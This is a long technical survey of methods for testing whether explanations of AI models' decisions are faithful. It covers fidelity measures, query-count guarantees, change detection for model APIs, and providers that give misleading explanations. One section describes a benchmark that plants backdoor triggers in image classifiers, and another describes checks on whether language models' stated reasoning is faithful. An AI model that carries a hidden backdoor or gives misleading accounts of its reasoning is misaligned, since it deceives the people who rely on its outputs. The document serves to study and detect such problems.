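| Fidelity measure | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
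| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The first two measures are correlations between the output changes an explanation implies and the actual changes, and Region Perturbation is a deletion test on blocks of pixels. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the poor scores to off-distribution inputs, since blacking out pixels hardly changes a black background but leaves strange marks on a textured one. They conclude that the measures are too unreliable for real use.

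That conclusion goes too far, because even a correct explanation can fall short of the expected score. In the loan example, the exact Shapley values had a correlation of only 0.85 over all sets of features, and the exact removal values 0.80, because income and record interact. A decision tree has many interactions, since each question depends on earlier answers, so 0.79 may be about right. Region Perturbation is based on the average drop in the output, which is only 0.47 for the loan applicant even with the best deletion order, because her score starts at 0.75 and can't fall below 0.10.

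The infidelity scores probably result from a mismatch of units. The supposedly perfect explanation has the right pixels, but its numbers don't measure effects on the output. The formula for the labels gives only values between −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree predicts averages of its training labels, so no perturbation can change the output by more than 1.84. An explanation that assigned zero to every pixel would therefore have an infidelity of at most 3.4, which is better than the supposedly perfect explanation's 6.0.

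The study is still good evidence against reading these measures as absolute grades, because the same explanation method scored 0.79 on one set of images and 0.30 on another. It included no false explanations, so it provides no evidence about how often the measures fail to catch them, and a measure that gave every explanation full marks would have ranked first.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) deliberately degrades an explanation method's results by adding more and more random noise, so the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. A good measure should reproduce this ranking, and the paper reports that its own measure did so more closely than existing ones. A checker with query access can do the same by gradually scrambling a reference attribution and seeing whether the check's score falls. If the score doesn't fall, the check can't detect even crude errors. Even a check that passes may miss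 a provider's false explanation, which needn't resemble random noise.

### Rules written into the data

Researchers know the rule behind synthetic data, but a model trained on the data may have learned a different one. Lago and colleagues tested two heat-map methods on 150 simulated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a precisely known position. Ablation CAM's heat maps overlapped with the lesions better than Eigen CAM's, but such overlap measures plausibility, not fidelity. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses texts in which neither the words nor their positions carry information about the class. If an attribution method keeps favouring certain words or positions in these texts, the bias probably comes from the method, although a model trained on noise may also memorise accidental patterns.

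Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, used synthetic data to look for explanatory inversion, their term for explanations based on the model's output instead of the inputs that produced it. For example, an explanation of a loan approval would be inverted if it cited the applicant's bank branch because customers of that branch usually get loans, when the model does not use the branch at all.

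The experiments use models trained on a known rule, with a misleading cue added only to the test data. In the tabular version, two of six features determine the target, and one of the four irrelevant features is overwritten at test time with a number that closely tracks the target. In the image version, the model distinguishes circles from squares, and every test image of a square has a bright pixel in one corner. In the text version, a sentence is positive if it contains "apple" or "banana", and the word "peach" appears in 95% of the positive test sentences. The models can't have learned these cues, so a faithful explanation should give them no importance.

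Tan and colleagues measure inversion by

IS = √( (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 )

R is the average correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the output when that feature is perturbed. F is the average change in the output from masking one feature at a time, weighted by the attributions. Inversion is measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

On the tabular data, the inversion score was between 22% and 28% without the cue and between 38% and 45% with it, for every combination of model and explanation method. The cosine similarity between the attributions and the features' true importance, which is 100% when the two lists are proportional, fell by only 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points when the cue was added. So the inversion score rose as the explanations got worse, but by much more than the similarity fell. The proposed remedy shrinks attributions that vary while the output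 stays the same. It reduced the effect of the cue by 1.8 points on average but increased it in four of 15 combinations.

Both parts of the score can penalise correct explanations. In a linear model, raising an applicant's income changes the score and the correct attribution for income by the same amount, so the correlation is 1, which the formula counts as complete reliance on the output. In the loan example, F is 0.36 for the removal values, 0.34 for the Shapley values and 0.40 for the concealing explanation. The concealing explanation scores highest because F rewards putting all the weight on the features with the largest individual effects. No explanation could score near 1, because no single feature changes the loan score by more than 0.40.

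The models also may not have ignored the cues. One of the explanation methods was occlusion (single-feature removal), which assigns exactly zero to anything the model ignores. If occlusion highlights the bright pixel, the network must be reacting to it, perhaps because the pixel is unlike anything in its training data, and the explanation is correct. Explanatory inversion is a reasonable concern, but this experiment can't establish how common it is.

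### Features planted in the model

Planting the feature during training largely avoids this problem, because the model learns to depend on it. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used a backdoor attack, a technique from computer security. They added a pattern, the trigger, to some training images and relabelled those images as a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns up to 100% of images with the trigger to the target class, so the trigger is the known cause of that classification.

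To test an attribution method, Yang and colleagues replace the pixels it ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean original. If the method has found the trigger, the network returns to the correct class. Restoring the original pixels keeps the image much closer to normal than blacking pixels out does. Yang and colleagues also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among those ranked highest.

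Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on three image datasets. Pixel-level gradient methods, including variants of Integrated Gradients, generally found the trigger better than Grad-CAM and another method with coarse maps. Grad-CAM had been the most stable method in the earlier comparison of heat maps, which is further evidence that stability and fidelity are different. The results also depended on whether the test used the attributions' signs or only their sizes, and on whether the methods explained probabilities or raw scores. Yang and colleagues had to leave out the largest images when they tested nearly invisible triggers, because even random attributions could undo the attack. They also excluded LIME and SHAP as computationally demanding and unreliable, so the benchmark has no results for the methods an outside checker would most likely use.

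The benchmark measures the fidelity of attribution methods, but researchers could also use its networks to test checks. They would give a check pairs of explanations, one marking the trigger and the other marking something else, and count how often it scored the correct one higher. The earlier experiment with AXE worked this way, with a protected feature in place of the trigger. AXE made no mistakes in that experiment, but the perturbation tests did, probably because the models behaved differently on artificial inputs.

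*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests checks on language models by editing a model in two ways, so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one edit changes Rihanna's occupation to researcher and the other changes it to lawyer. Both versions then answer that she is not a singer, but an explanation that mentions research is faithful only to the first. A check's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Random guessing would score 0.50.

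| Check | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Cutting it short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes to it | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
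| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

(The first figure is for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the second for Gemma 2 with 9 billion. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation.)

The checks performed poorly. Paraphrasing beat chance significantly in five of its eight tests, but its best score was only 0.61, and no check beat chance significantly on the multi-step questions. Paraphrasing probably did comparatively well because it leaves normal text, whereas cutting the reasoning short can leave broken sentences that the model would rarely encounter. Two other checks, which return only pass or fail, scored below 0.08, mostly because they gave both explanations the same result and a tie counts as a failure.

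The results for analogies are less reliable. Zaman and Srivastava tested their edits by measuring how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, since the faithful one should be more predictable. On analogies, it was more predictable in less than half of cases. The edits had probably failed in many cases, so CC-SHAP's extreme results of 0.32 and 0.94 are not good evidence for or against it.

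### Comparing the checks with one another

When the right explanation is unknown, researchers can still measure how far the checks agree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests to two common fidelity measures and judged both unreliable. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues compared ten measures against a different set of conditions. The best one, which flips pixels in order of importance, was still imperfect. Such studies depend on assumptions about how a good measure should behave.

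*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines why measures disagree and proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency is the test described earlier that keeps only an explanation's top features, and comprehensiveness is the one that removes them. According to the paper, fidelity measures differ in which inputs they compare, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues regard these differences as choices that the general idea of fidelity leaves open, rather than errors in measuring one fixed quantity.

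If they are right, a check has an error rate only for a particular claim, so a study has to decide which claim it is testing before it can count mistakes. For example, the concealing explanation is accurate if it means income and record alone would bring the applicant's score to 0.50, but false if it means her postcode made no difference.

Agreement between checks can't replace knowing the right explanation. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines whether training a language model to do better on one faithfulness measure also improves its results on others, but explicitly doesn't claim to validate any of the measures. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to judge whether a reasoning trace is faithful, with "uncertain" as a third option. The accuracy of those verdicts is limited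 by how well the judge can infer faithfulness from the text.

Comparing an explanation with random attributions doesn't show how close it is to a perfect one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP's ranking of features with the model's measured sensitivity to each one. The rank correlation was 0.63 on house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, where the eleven chemical features are correlated. Random attributions scored about zero. SHAP was clearly better than random, but we can't tell whether 0.29 indicates a poor explanation without knowing what a perfect one would score on the wine data.

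### Randomising the weights

A common sanity check tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In the procedure DFKI describes, the researcher replaces a neural network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, explains the same input again, and measures how similar the two explanations are. If the explanation hardly changes, it probably contains little information about what the model learned. A related check shifts all the inputs and adjusts the network's first layer to keep its outputs the same. The explanation should then stay the same too.

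An outsider can't do either, because both require changing the model's internal numbers. The bank's applicants, for example, can't make the bank scramble its model and send them new letters.

Weight randomisation mainly tests the explanation method, so a checker who knows the method can run the test on a stand-in, such as a public model of the same type. If the explanations barely change when the stand-in's weights are randomised, the method probably ignores much of what a model has learned, and the provider's explanations are suspect too. For methods that only query the model, such as LIME and SHAP, the checker can run the software on any function, including one that returns random scores.

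A pass by the explanation software on a stand-in model is much weaker evidence about the provider. The provider may have changed the software, used other settings or edited the results. A bank could truthfully say it used SHAP, which would pass the test, and still send everyone the concealing explanation. Yang and colleagues object that a randomised network is a different model, so the check can't show whether the explanation of the original was right.

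### How much a flag is worth

Even a check with known error rates can mislead if most explanations are faithful. Suppose a check flags 90% of unfaithful explanations and 20% of faithful ones, and that one explanation in ten is unfaithful. Among 1,000 explanations, it flags 90 of the 100 unfaithful ones and 180 of the 900 faithful ones, so only a third of the 270 flagged explanations are unfaithful.

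In general, if p is the share of unfaithful explanations, h the share of these that the check flags, and a the share of faithful explanations that it flags, the probability that a flagged explanation is unfaithful is

h·p / ( h·p + a·(1 − p) )

Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, and a check flags 90 of them along with 20% of the faithful ones. A flagged explanation then has a 33% chance of being unfaithful. Catching all 100 would raise that chance only to 36%, while reducing false alarms from 20% to 5% would raise it to 67%. The check is more useful for clearing explanations, since only 10 of the 730 it doesn't flag (1.4%) are unfaithful. If the checker first narrows the pool to suspicious cases, and half of those are unfaithful, a flag is right 82% of the time.

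If we added a second check with the same error rates, both checks would flag 81 unfaithful and 36 faithful explanations, so 69% of the explanations flagged by both would be unfaithful. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is probably not true of two perturbation tests that use the same replacement value.

The error rates are estimates. If a researcher tries the check on 50 explanations known to be faithful and it flags 10, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that a flagged explanation is unfaithful would be between 23% and 47%.

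### Whether error rates carry over to large models

The decision trees and small image networks used in these tests may be a poor guide to a large proprietary model, and the evidence mostly supports this concern. Faithfulness Correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 between two decision trees trained on similar pictures. Replacing the reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.82 for one language model and 0.28 for another of similar size on the same questions. If results differ this much between small models, there is little reason to expect them to hold for a much larger one.

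There is also no known correction for model size. Zaman and Srivastava repeated four of their checks on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no clear trend. Paraphrasing improved with size on fact checking and counting but got worse on analogies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that the "known" answers in such studies are tied to particular tasks and interventions, and recommends finding out where each measure fails instead of looking for a universal one.

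If a check fails on a small model because of its arithmetic, it can fail the same way on a larger one. For example, a false attribution can pass a check that its scores sum to the required total, whatever the model's size. Testing on a small model can therefore prove that a check can fail, but a check that works there may still fail on other models.

For language models, a checker can sometimes measure the error rate on the proprietary model itself. Zaman and Srivastava made most of their edits by adding facts to the prompt, which requires no access to the weights. When they edited the weights instead, the checks' scores followed much the same pattern, with correlations of at least 0.90. A checker could plant different facts that lead to the same answer, confirm that removing or changing them alters the answer, and count how often the check identifies the right explanation. The resulting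 error rate would apply to planted facts, which may be easier to detect than the reasons a model ordinarily relies on.

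## How many queries a probabilistic guarantee needs

Any check on a black-box model can use only a limited number of queries, and an explanation that has held so far may fail on the next one. But checkers who can submit any input can calculate how much they can conclude from a given number of queries. A few hundred are usually enough to show that an explanation holds for most nearby inputs, even if the model has thousands of features, but millions may be too few to show that it holds for all of them.

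The checker first has to define "holds" and "nearby". An attribution might hold for a changed application if its implied change in score is within 0.10 of the actual change, and "nearby" might mean any application that differs from the original in up to five features. The loan model has only 16 possible applications, so the checker can try them all, but with many more features the checker has to sample.

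### Most nearby inputs

Suppose the checker draws N nearby inputs at random, independently of each other, and the explanation fails on a share p̂ of them. The true failure rate p is the share of all nearby inputs on which it fails. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

If the checker accepts a probability δ of such an error, setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for N gives

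N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so the checker needs ln(40)/0.005 queries, or 738.

| Error margin | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra queries, but cutting the margin of error to a fifth takes 25 times as many. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, because the checker estimates only how often the explanation holds, and each query tests that once. For the same reason, an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one.

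The checker needs fewer queries if the explanation doesn't fail on any of them. If the true failure rate were above ε, the probability of N successes in a row would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at 0.05, this falls below 5% after 59 queries, so 59 successes and no failures show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. But good explanations often miss this standard. One that fails on 1% of nearby inputs has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 queries.

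### Soft stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), Jin, Xue and colleagues apply these calculations to explanations that select a set of features, such as the quarter with the highest attributions. They mask all the other features, then unmask a few and check whether the model's prediction changes. In one example, a classifier recognises a loggerhead turtle from only the parts of a photograph that LIME selects, but predicts a coral reef when three more parts are unmasked.

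An explanation has hard stability if the prediction survives every possible addition of up to r features. Soft stability measures how often it survives:

τᵣ = Pr[ f(selected features plus a random addition) = f(selected features alone) ]

where the addition is drawn uniformly from all sets of up to r other features. The experiments used 150 samples per explanation, for a margin of 0.1 and 90% confidence. On 2,000 photographs divided into 196 patches, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, and every method did better than a random selection of patches. The methods were harder to tell apart on short texts.

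The only earlier way to certify this kind of stability replaces the model with a smoothed version, which averages the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the input. The smoothed model is less accurate, and with three quarters of the features masked on average, the method can certify additions of at most two features. Sampling works on the original model, which matters to an outsider because the bank uses that model to make its decisions.

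An explanation can have a high stability rate and still have a serious weakness. If it selects 49 of the 196 patches, there are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the others. Of these, 98% add exactly three patches and only 147 add a single patch, so τ₃ could be above 0.999 even if every single-patch addition changed the prediction. Jin and colleagues mention the stricter alternative of calculating a separate rate for each number of added features and reporting the lowest.

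The definition also compares the prediction after features are added with the prediction for the masked input, which may differ from the one being explained. Suppose the bank approves applicants who score at least 0.60, and explains an approval by long employment alone. An application with only long employment scores 0.10, so the bank would refuse it. Adding any one or two other features would not change the refusal, so the explanation has a perfect τ₂, even though employment has no effect and the real applicant got the loan. A checker should therefore confirm separately that the selected features alone lead to the original decision.

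Jin and colleagues describe a run without failures as certifying hard stability. However, their theorem establishes only that at most a fraction ε of the additions would change the prediction, which is still a claim about most inputs.

### Which inputs the average covers

An explanation may also fail rarely over all nearby inputs but often among the inputs it applies to. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a loan approval explained by two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. The explanation's relevance error is 0.02 if the model would refuse 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions. For a rule like this one, the relevance error is one minus the sufficiency described earlier.

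Fidelity error, as they define it, is the average squared gap between the explanation and the model over all nearby inputs, most of which may not meet the conditions. For linear explanations that use at most k yes/no features and match the model exactly on the original case, Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ · fidelity error

where σ determines how closely the sampled inputs resemble the original. Each feature changes with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), so the factor in front is one divided by the probability that an input keeps all k explained features. At σ = 0, every feature changes half the time. With five explained features, only one input in 32 keeps them all, and a fidelity error of 0.02 is compatible with a relevance error as high as 0.64. At σ = 2, each feature changes 12% of the time, and the limit falls to 0.04.

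The checker can avoid this problem by keeping the explained features fixed and varying only the others, so that all 738 queries go to inputs the rule covers. Finding the best explanation is much harder than testing a given one. Koriche and colleagues prove that minimising the relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks. Their approximate methods need a sample that grows with k and with the logarithm of the number of features, because they use it to choose among many candidates.

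### Every nearby input

A photograph divided into 64 segments, each either visible or masked, has more than 10¹⁹ versions. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses this figure to show why sampling can't cover all perturbations, and stresses that failing to find a harmful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. Its method covers the whole set by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values that a network can produce for any input within given limits, which requires the network's weights.

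A checker without access to the model's weights can refute the claim that an explanation always holds by finding one counterexample. It cannot prove the claim by querying, however many queries agree with the explanation, because an unrestricted model may behave differently on any untested input.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use such a search to estimate how far an explanation extends. Their method, Ecertify, looks for the largest cube around a case in which the explanation stays accurate. The cube contains every input whose features each differ from those of the case by at most w, the half-width. The explanation has to work as a surrogate that predicts an output e(x) for other inputs. If g(x) is the model's output, the goal is the largest w for which

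1 − |g(x) − e(x)| ≥ θ for every x in the cube

The left-hand side is the fidelity at x. The main experiments used θ = 0.75, which allows errors of up to 0.25. That tolerance would be too large for the loan model. Written as a formula, the concealing explanation predicts 0.10 + 0.325·A + 0.325·B. When only the applicant's postcode changes, this prediction is wrong by exactly 0.25, which θ = 0.75 allows. A checker needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest effect they want to detect.

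Ecertify searches by doubling and halving. Suppose an explanation with one numerical feature is accurate up to a half-width of 0.60, and the search starts at 0.10. It finds no failure at 0.10, 0.20 or 0.40, so it doubles the width each time. At 0.80 it finds a failing input 0.70 from the case. It then tries 0.55, halfway between the last width that passed and the failure, and keeps narrowing the gap for a fixed number of steps. At each step it queries only the part of the cube outside the region that has already passed. With ten steps and up to 1,000 queries per step, one explanation can take 10,000 queries.

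Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways to allocate the queries within each region. The uniform strategy draws every input at random. The incremental strategy picks random centres and samples a small cloud of inputs around each, using more centres and smaller clouds in each round. The adaptive strategy also starts from random centres, but repeatedly drops the half of them where the explanation did best and samples more inputs around the rest.

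### How accurate the certified widths are

To test these strategies, Dhurandhar and colleagues built an artificial model with d features whose output near the original case is the sum of the features. The explanation predicts three quarters of that sum, so at θ = 0.75 it is accurate up to a half-width of exactly 1/d. With ten features the right answer is 0.10. The strategies returned these averages over ten runs:

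| Queries per region | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.100 |

An average above 0.10 means at least one run certified a cube containing failures. With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per region, the averages were 0.000089 to 0.000094, close to the correct 0.0001. Those runs took 5 to 113 seconds, compared with 73 minutes for a general optimisation tool adapted to the same task.

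These results look better than random sampling alone could produce. With ten features, a cube of half-width 0.12 is already too large, but failing inputs fill only about one ten-millionth of it, so ten thousand uniform queries would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one. The accuracy may instead come from how the search responds to a failing input. It sets the new upper limit to the smallest deviation among the input's features, ignoring any within the width already certified. For a random input from a ten-dimensional cube of half-width 1, the smallest deviation averages 1/11, which happens to be near the right answer for this model. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average or largest deviation instead, the search overestimated the width for models with many features. The rule they chose is sensibly cautious, but the experiment doesn't establish that the sampling finds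 rare failures.

They also applied Ecertify to real data, including a credit dataset with 23 features. LIME's explanations typically got wider cubes than SHAP's. In one case, though, LIME's explanation had a fidelity of 0.87 for the applicant it was explaining, and in another its fidelity fell below 0.75, so it got no cube. SHAP's explanations typically matched the model exactly on the applicant but were accurate over a shorter distance. A wide cube therefore shows that an explanation generalises, but a checker still has to measure separately how well it fits the original case.

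Explanations of other applicants inside a cube had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the certified explanation, compared with 0.61 for applicants outside it. Reusing certified explanations for other applicants avoided about 80% of the queries that LIME would have made. But Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as covered if 60% of her features fell within the cube's limits. When they required 80%, the cubes covered almost no other applicants. The reused explanations still mostly had fidelity above 0.75, but this was only observed on this dataset. The certificate doesn't guarantee it, because it applies only to inputs entirely inside the cube.

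### The chance of missing the worst input

Dhurandhar and colleagues prove a bound for each strategy. The one for uniform sampling is the easiest to derive. Let F be the share of the region in which the fidelity is within some small margin of its worst value. A random query misses this part with probability 1 − F, and Q independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F). The probability of finding a near-worst input is therefore at least

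1 − exp(−Q·F)

If Q is 1,000 and F is 0.001, this is 63%. To reach 95%, Q·F has to be about 3, so the checker needs about 3,000 queries.

F can be extremely small when there are many features. Suppose an explanation fails only in one corner of the cube, and the corner covers half the cube's width in each dimension. With two features it fills a quarter of the cube, and with 20 features it fills 1/2²⁰, or less than a millionth. Finding it with 95% confidence takes about 3.1 million queries. A checker who makes 738 queries will almost certainly see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 5%. That conclusion is correct, but the explanation still fails for an applicant whose case lies in that corner.

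The adaptive strategy can do much better if the explanation gets gradually less accurate towards the corner, because its queries move in that direction. If the model has a sharp cut-off and the explanation is equally accurate everywhere outside the corner, the early queries don't help find the corner.

The more serious difficulty is that the checker doesn't know F, which Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate from the fidelities they observed. But a sample that missed the worst region contains little information about that region's size. For the artificial model with ten features and 1,000 uniform queries per region, they report an estimated bound of 1.000, but inputs within their margin of 0.01 from the worst fidelity fill less than a trillionth of the correct cube, so the formula guarantees practically nothing. Another estimate in the same paper, based on the gap between the two lowest fidelities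 found, is 0.24. This estimate is strictly valid only as the number of queries grows without limit, but it better reflects how little 1,000 queries can prove here.

A checker who knows how fast the model's output can change doesn't need to estimate F. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a linear explanation with weights α is exact for the original case, the explanation's error stays within a tolerance t for every input up to a distance of t / (‖α‖ + L) from that case. This guarantee requires no queries, but an outsider rarely knows L.

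### What the guarantees assume

All these calculations assume that the queries come from the distribution named in the claim. Uniform sampling from a cube makes every combination of values equally likely, including combinations that no applicant would have. It also favours distant inputs. In 20 dimensions, 88% of the samples will on average have at least one feature more than 90% of the way from the centre to the limit of what counts as nearby. A checker who wants a guarantee about real applicants should sample from realistic applications instead.

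The checker also has to fix the number of queries in advance. An explanation that fails on 5% of nearby inputs has about a 5% chance of getting through the 59-query test without a failure. If the checker repeats the test up to ten times and reports the first pass, that chance rises to 39%.

Testing many explanations causes the same problem. With 95% confidence for each of 100 explanations, up to five of the estimated failure rates could be expected to miss by more than the margin. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of claims m:

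N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For 100 explanations, this means 1,659 queries each instead of 738, or 165,900 in total. The same correction applies to claims about many features, though one random sample can sometimes serve for all of them. If the checker only wants the average failure rate across all customers, 738 queries are enough in total, each using a newly drawn customer and one random change to that customer's input.

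### Labels, rate limits and random answers

If the model returns only a label, the checker can still use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how often a decision contradicts the explanation. But this guarantee doesn't cover effects too small to change the decision, such as the postcode's effect at an approval threshold of 0.45. Ecertify's measure of fidelity can't be computed without the model's score.

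With a rate limit of 100 queries a day, a checker needs eight days to make the 738 queries for one kind of claim and 86 years to make the 3.1 million for the other.

Some models, especially language models, randomly give different answers to the same input. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if the draws are independent, but the estimated failure rate now includes disagreements that the perturbation didn't cause. The checker can repeat the original question to measure how often the answer changes without a perturbation, and subtract that rate from the estimated failure rate. Estimating the difference to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 queries for each rate, or 7,000 in total. Random answers are a bigger problem for the claim that an explanation always holds, because a single failure no longer refutes it.

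### Models that change during the test

The guarantees also assume that the model stays the same. If an update raises the failure rate from 2% to 20% halfway through the test, the checker will estimate about 11%, which is wrong for both versions.

Such changes are common enough to matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses at which customers query language models) over more than four months. The checks detected 37 suspected changes at 29 (15%) of the endpoints. Most of those 29 served models with public weights, so customers might have expected them to stay the same. The providers didn't confirm individual changes, although one said it makes them regularly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that even a dated model name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", may not guarantee the same configuration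 from one week to the next.

The hourly checks relied on the probabilities that models assign to their words, which many endpoints don't expose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only ordinary answers. It finds "border inputs", for which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter how often each answer appears, and compares the answers over time. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and a trial covered 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for all endpoints.

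A checker can do something similar by repeating control questions throughout the test. Submitting the other queries in random order also helps, because an update will then affect all kinds of perturbation about equally. If the control answers shift, the checker should analyse the queries before and after the shift separately, and may have to start again. A small update could still go unnoticed. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, earlier research found that tests based only on outputs can't reliably detect when a provider subtly substitutes one model for another.

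## When the provider supplies the explanations and may mislead

A few hundred queries to a model can show whether an explanation holds for most nearby inputs, but a refused loan applicant can rarely make any. She has only the decision and a letter explaining it, both from a bank that may not want her to know the real reason.

### One explanation fits many models

Suppose the bank approves scores of at least 0.60. An applicant with a stable income, a clean record, short employment and an unfavoured postcode scores 0.50, so the bank refuses her and writes that her employment history was too short. She can check that her employment history is short and that the bank refused her, and both facts fit the letter. They would fit it equally well if the bank instead used a harmless rule that ignored postcodes and required a stable income, a clean record and long employment.

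Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a harmless rule of this kind always exists. The title refers to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. They divide the features into those the provider can admit to using and those it wants to hide. Half of all possible rules that use only the admissible features would give a person the same decision she received, whatever that decision was. In the loan example, income, record and employment distinguish eight kinds of applicant, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, and 128 of them refuse applicants like her. The bank could present any of these 128 as the rule it used, and nothing about her own case would contradict the explanation.

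An explanation can still be obviously false, for example if the letter cites short employment to someone who has had the same job for twenty years. But nobody can verify an explanation from one case. Le Merrer and Trédan apply this point to the Facebook button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. Other researchers had already found those explanations incomplete and potentially misleading.

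A second case can be enough to expose a false explanation. If another applicant has the same income, record and employment but a favoured postcode, she scores 0.75 and gets the loan. No rule that ignores postcodes could treat the two women differently. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair, and prove that a model has at least one incoherent pair exactly when it uses a hidden feature. If the model uses one, a checker who tried every possible input would find such a pair, but with more than a few features there are too many inputs to try.

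### Explanations between opposed parties

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations work much better between parties who want the same thing. Developers debugging their own model have good reason to choose the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to choose an explanation the applicant can't contest, because she may use it to contest the decision. We often trust experts' explanations because the experts would lose our trust if those explanations kept turning out wrong, but an applicant who gets a single letter can't put that pressure on the bank.

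Bordt and colleagues also point out that a provider can influence an explanation without falsifying anything. The provider chooses the explanation method, the settings and the reference data, and it determines the exact shape of the boundary between approval and refusal when it trains the model. They used four methods to explain the same model's prediction for one person, based on the same 12 features. SHAP gave a large attribution to the first feature, while DiCE, which works from counterfactuals, gave its largest to the ninth.

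The bank in the loan example has similar freedom to choose an explanation. For the applicant who scored 0.75, Shapley values rank the postcode first and single-feature removal ranks it third. If the bank's letters list only the two main factors, it can leave out the postcode by choosing removal, without getting any number wrong.

Bordt and colleagues go further and say that a complicated black-box model generally has no single true reason for a decision. This is fair for rankings, but it doesn't excuse the concealing explanation, which is false whichever method is used to check it.

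Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing explanations is worthwhile. They argue that a test can at best show that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and that an examiner who can do more should usually test the decisions directly. For example, an examiner who can submit two applications that differ only in postcode will learn whether the postcode matters, whatever reason the provider gives. That seems right for discrimination, but the examiner can still use the explanation to choose which claim to test, and giving a false reason can be a wrong in itself. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave providers any discretion would have to forbid black-box models for such decisions and require models that people can read.

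### Pooling decisions and explanations

Applicants who pool their letters can at least check them for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how much such a group can learn from a random sample of cases, without choosing any inputs.

In their framework, an explanation of case x has two parts. One is a region R, the set of cases to which the explanation applies. The other is a simple rule g that predicts the model's decision for every case in the region. The local error is the share of real cases in the region for which the rule is wrong:

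Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write it as

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

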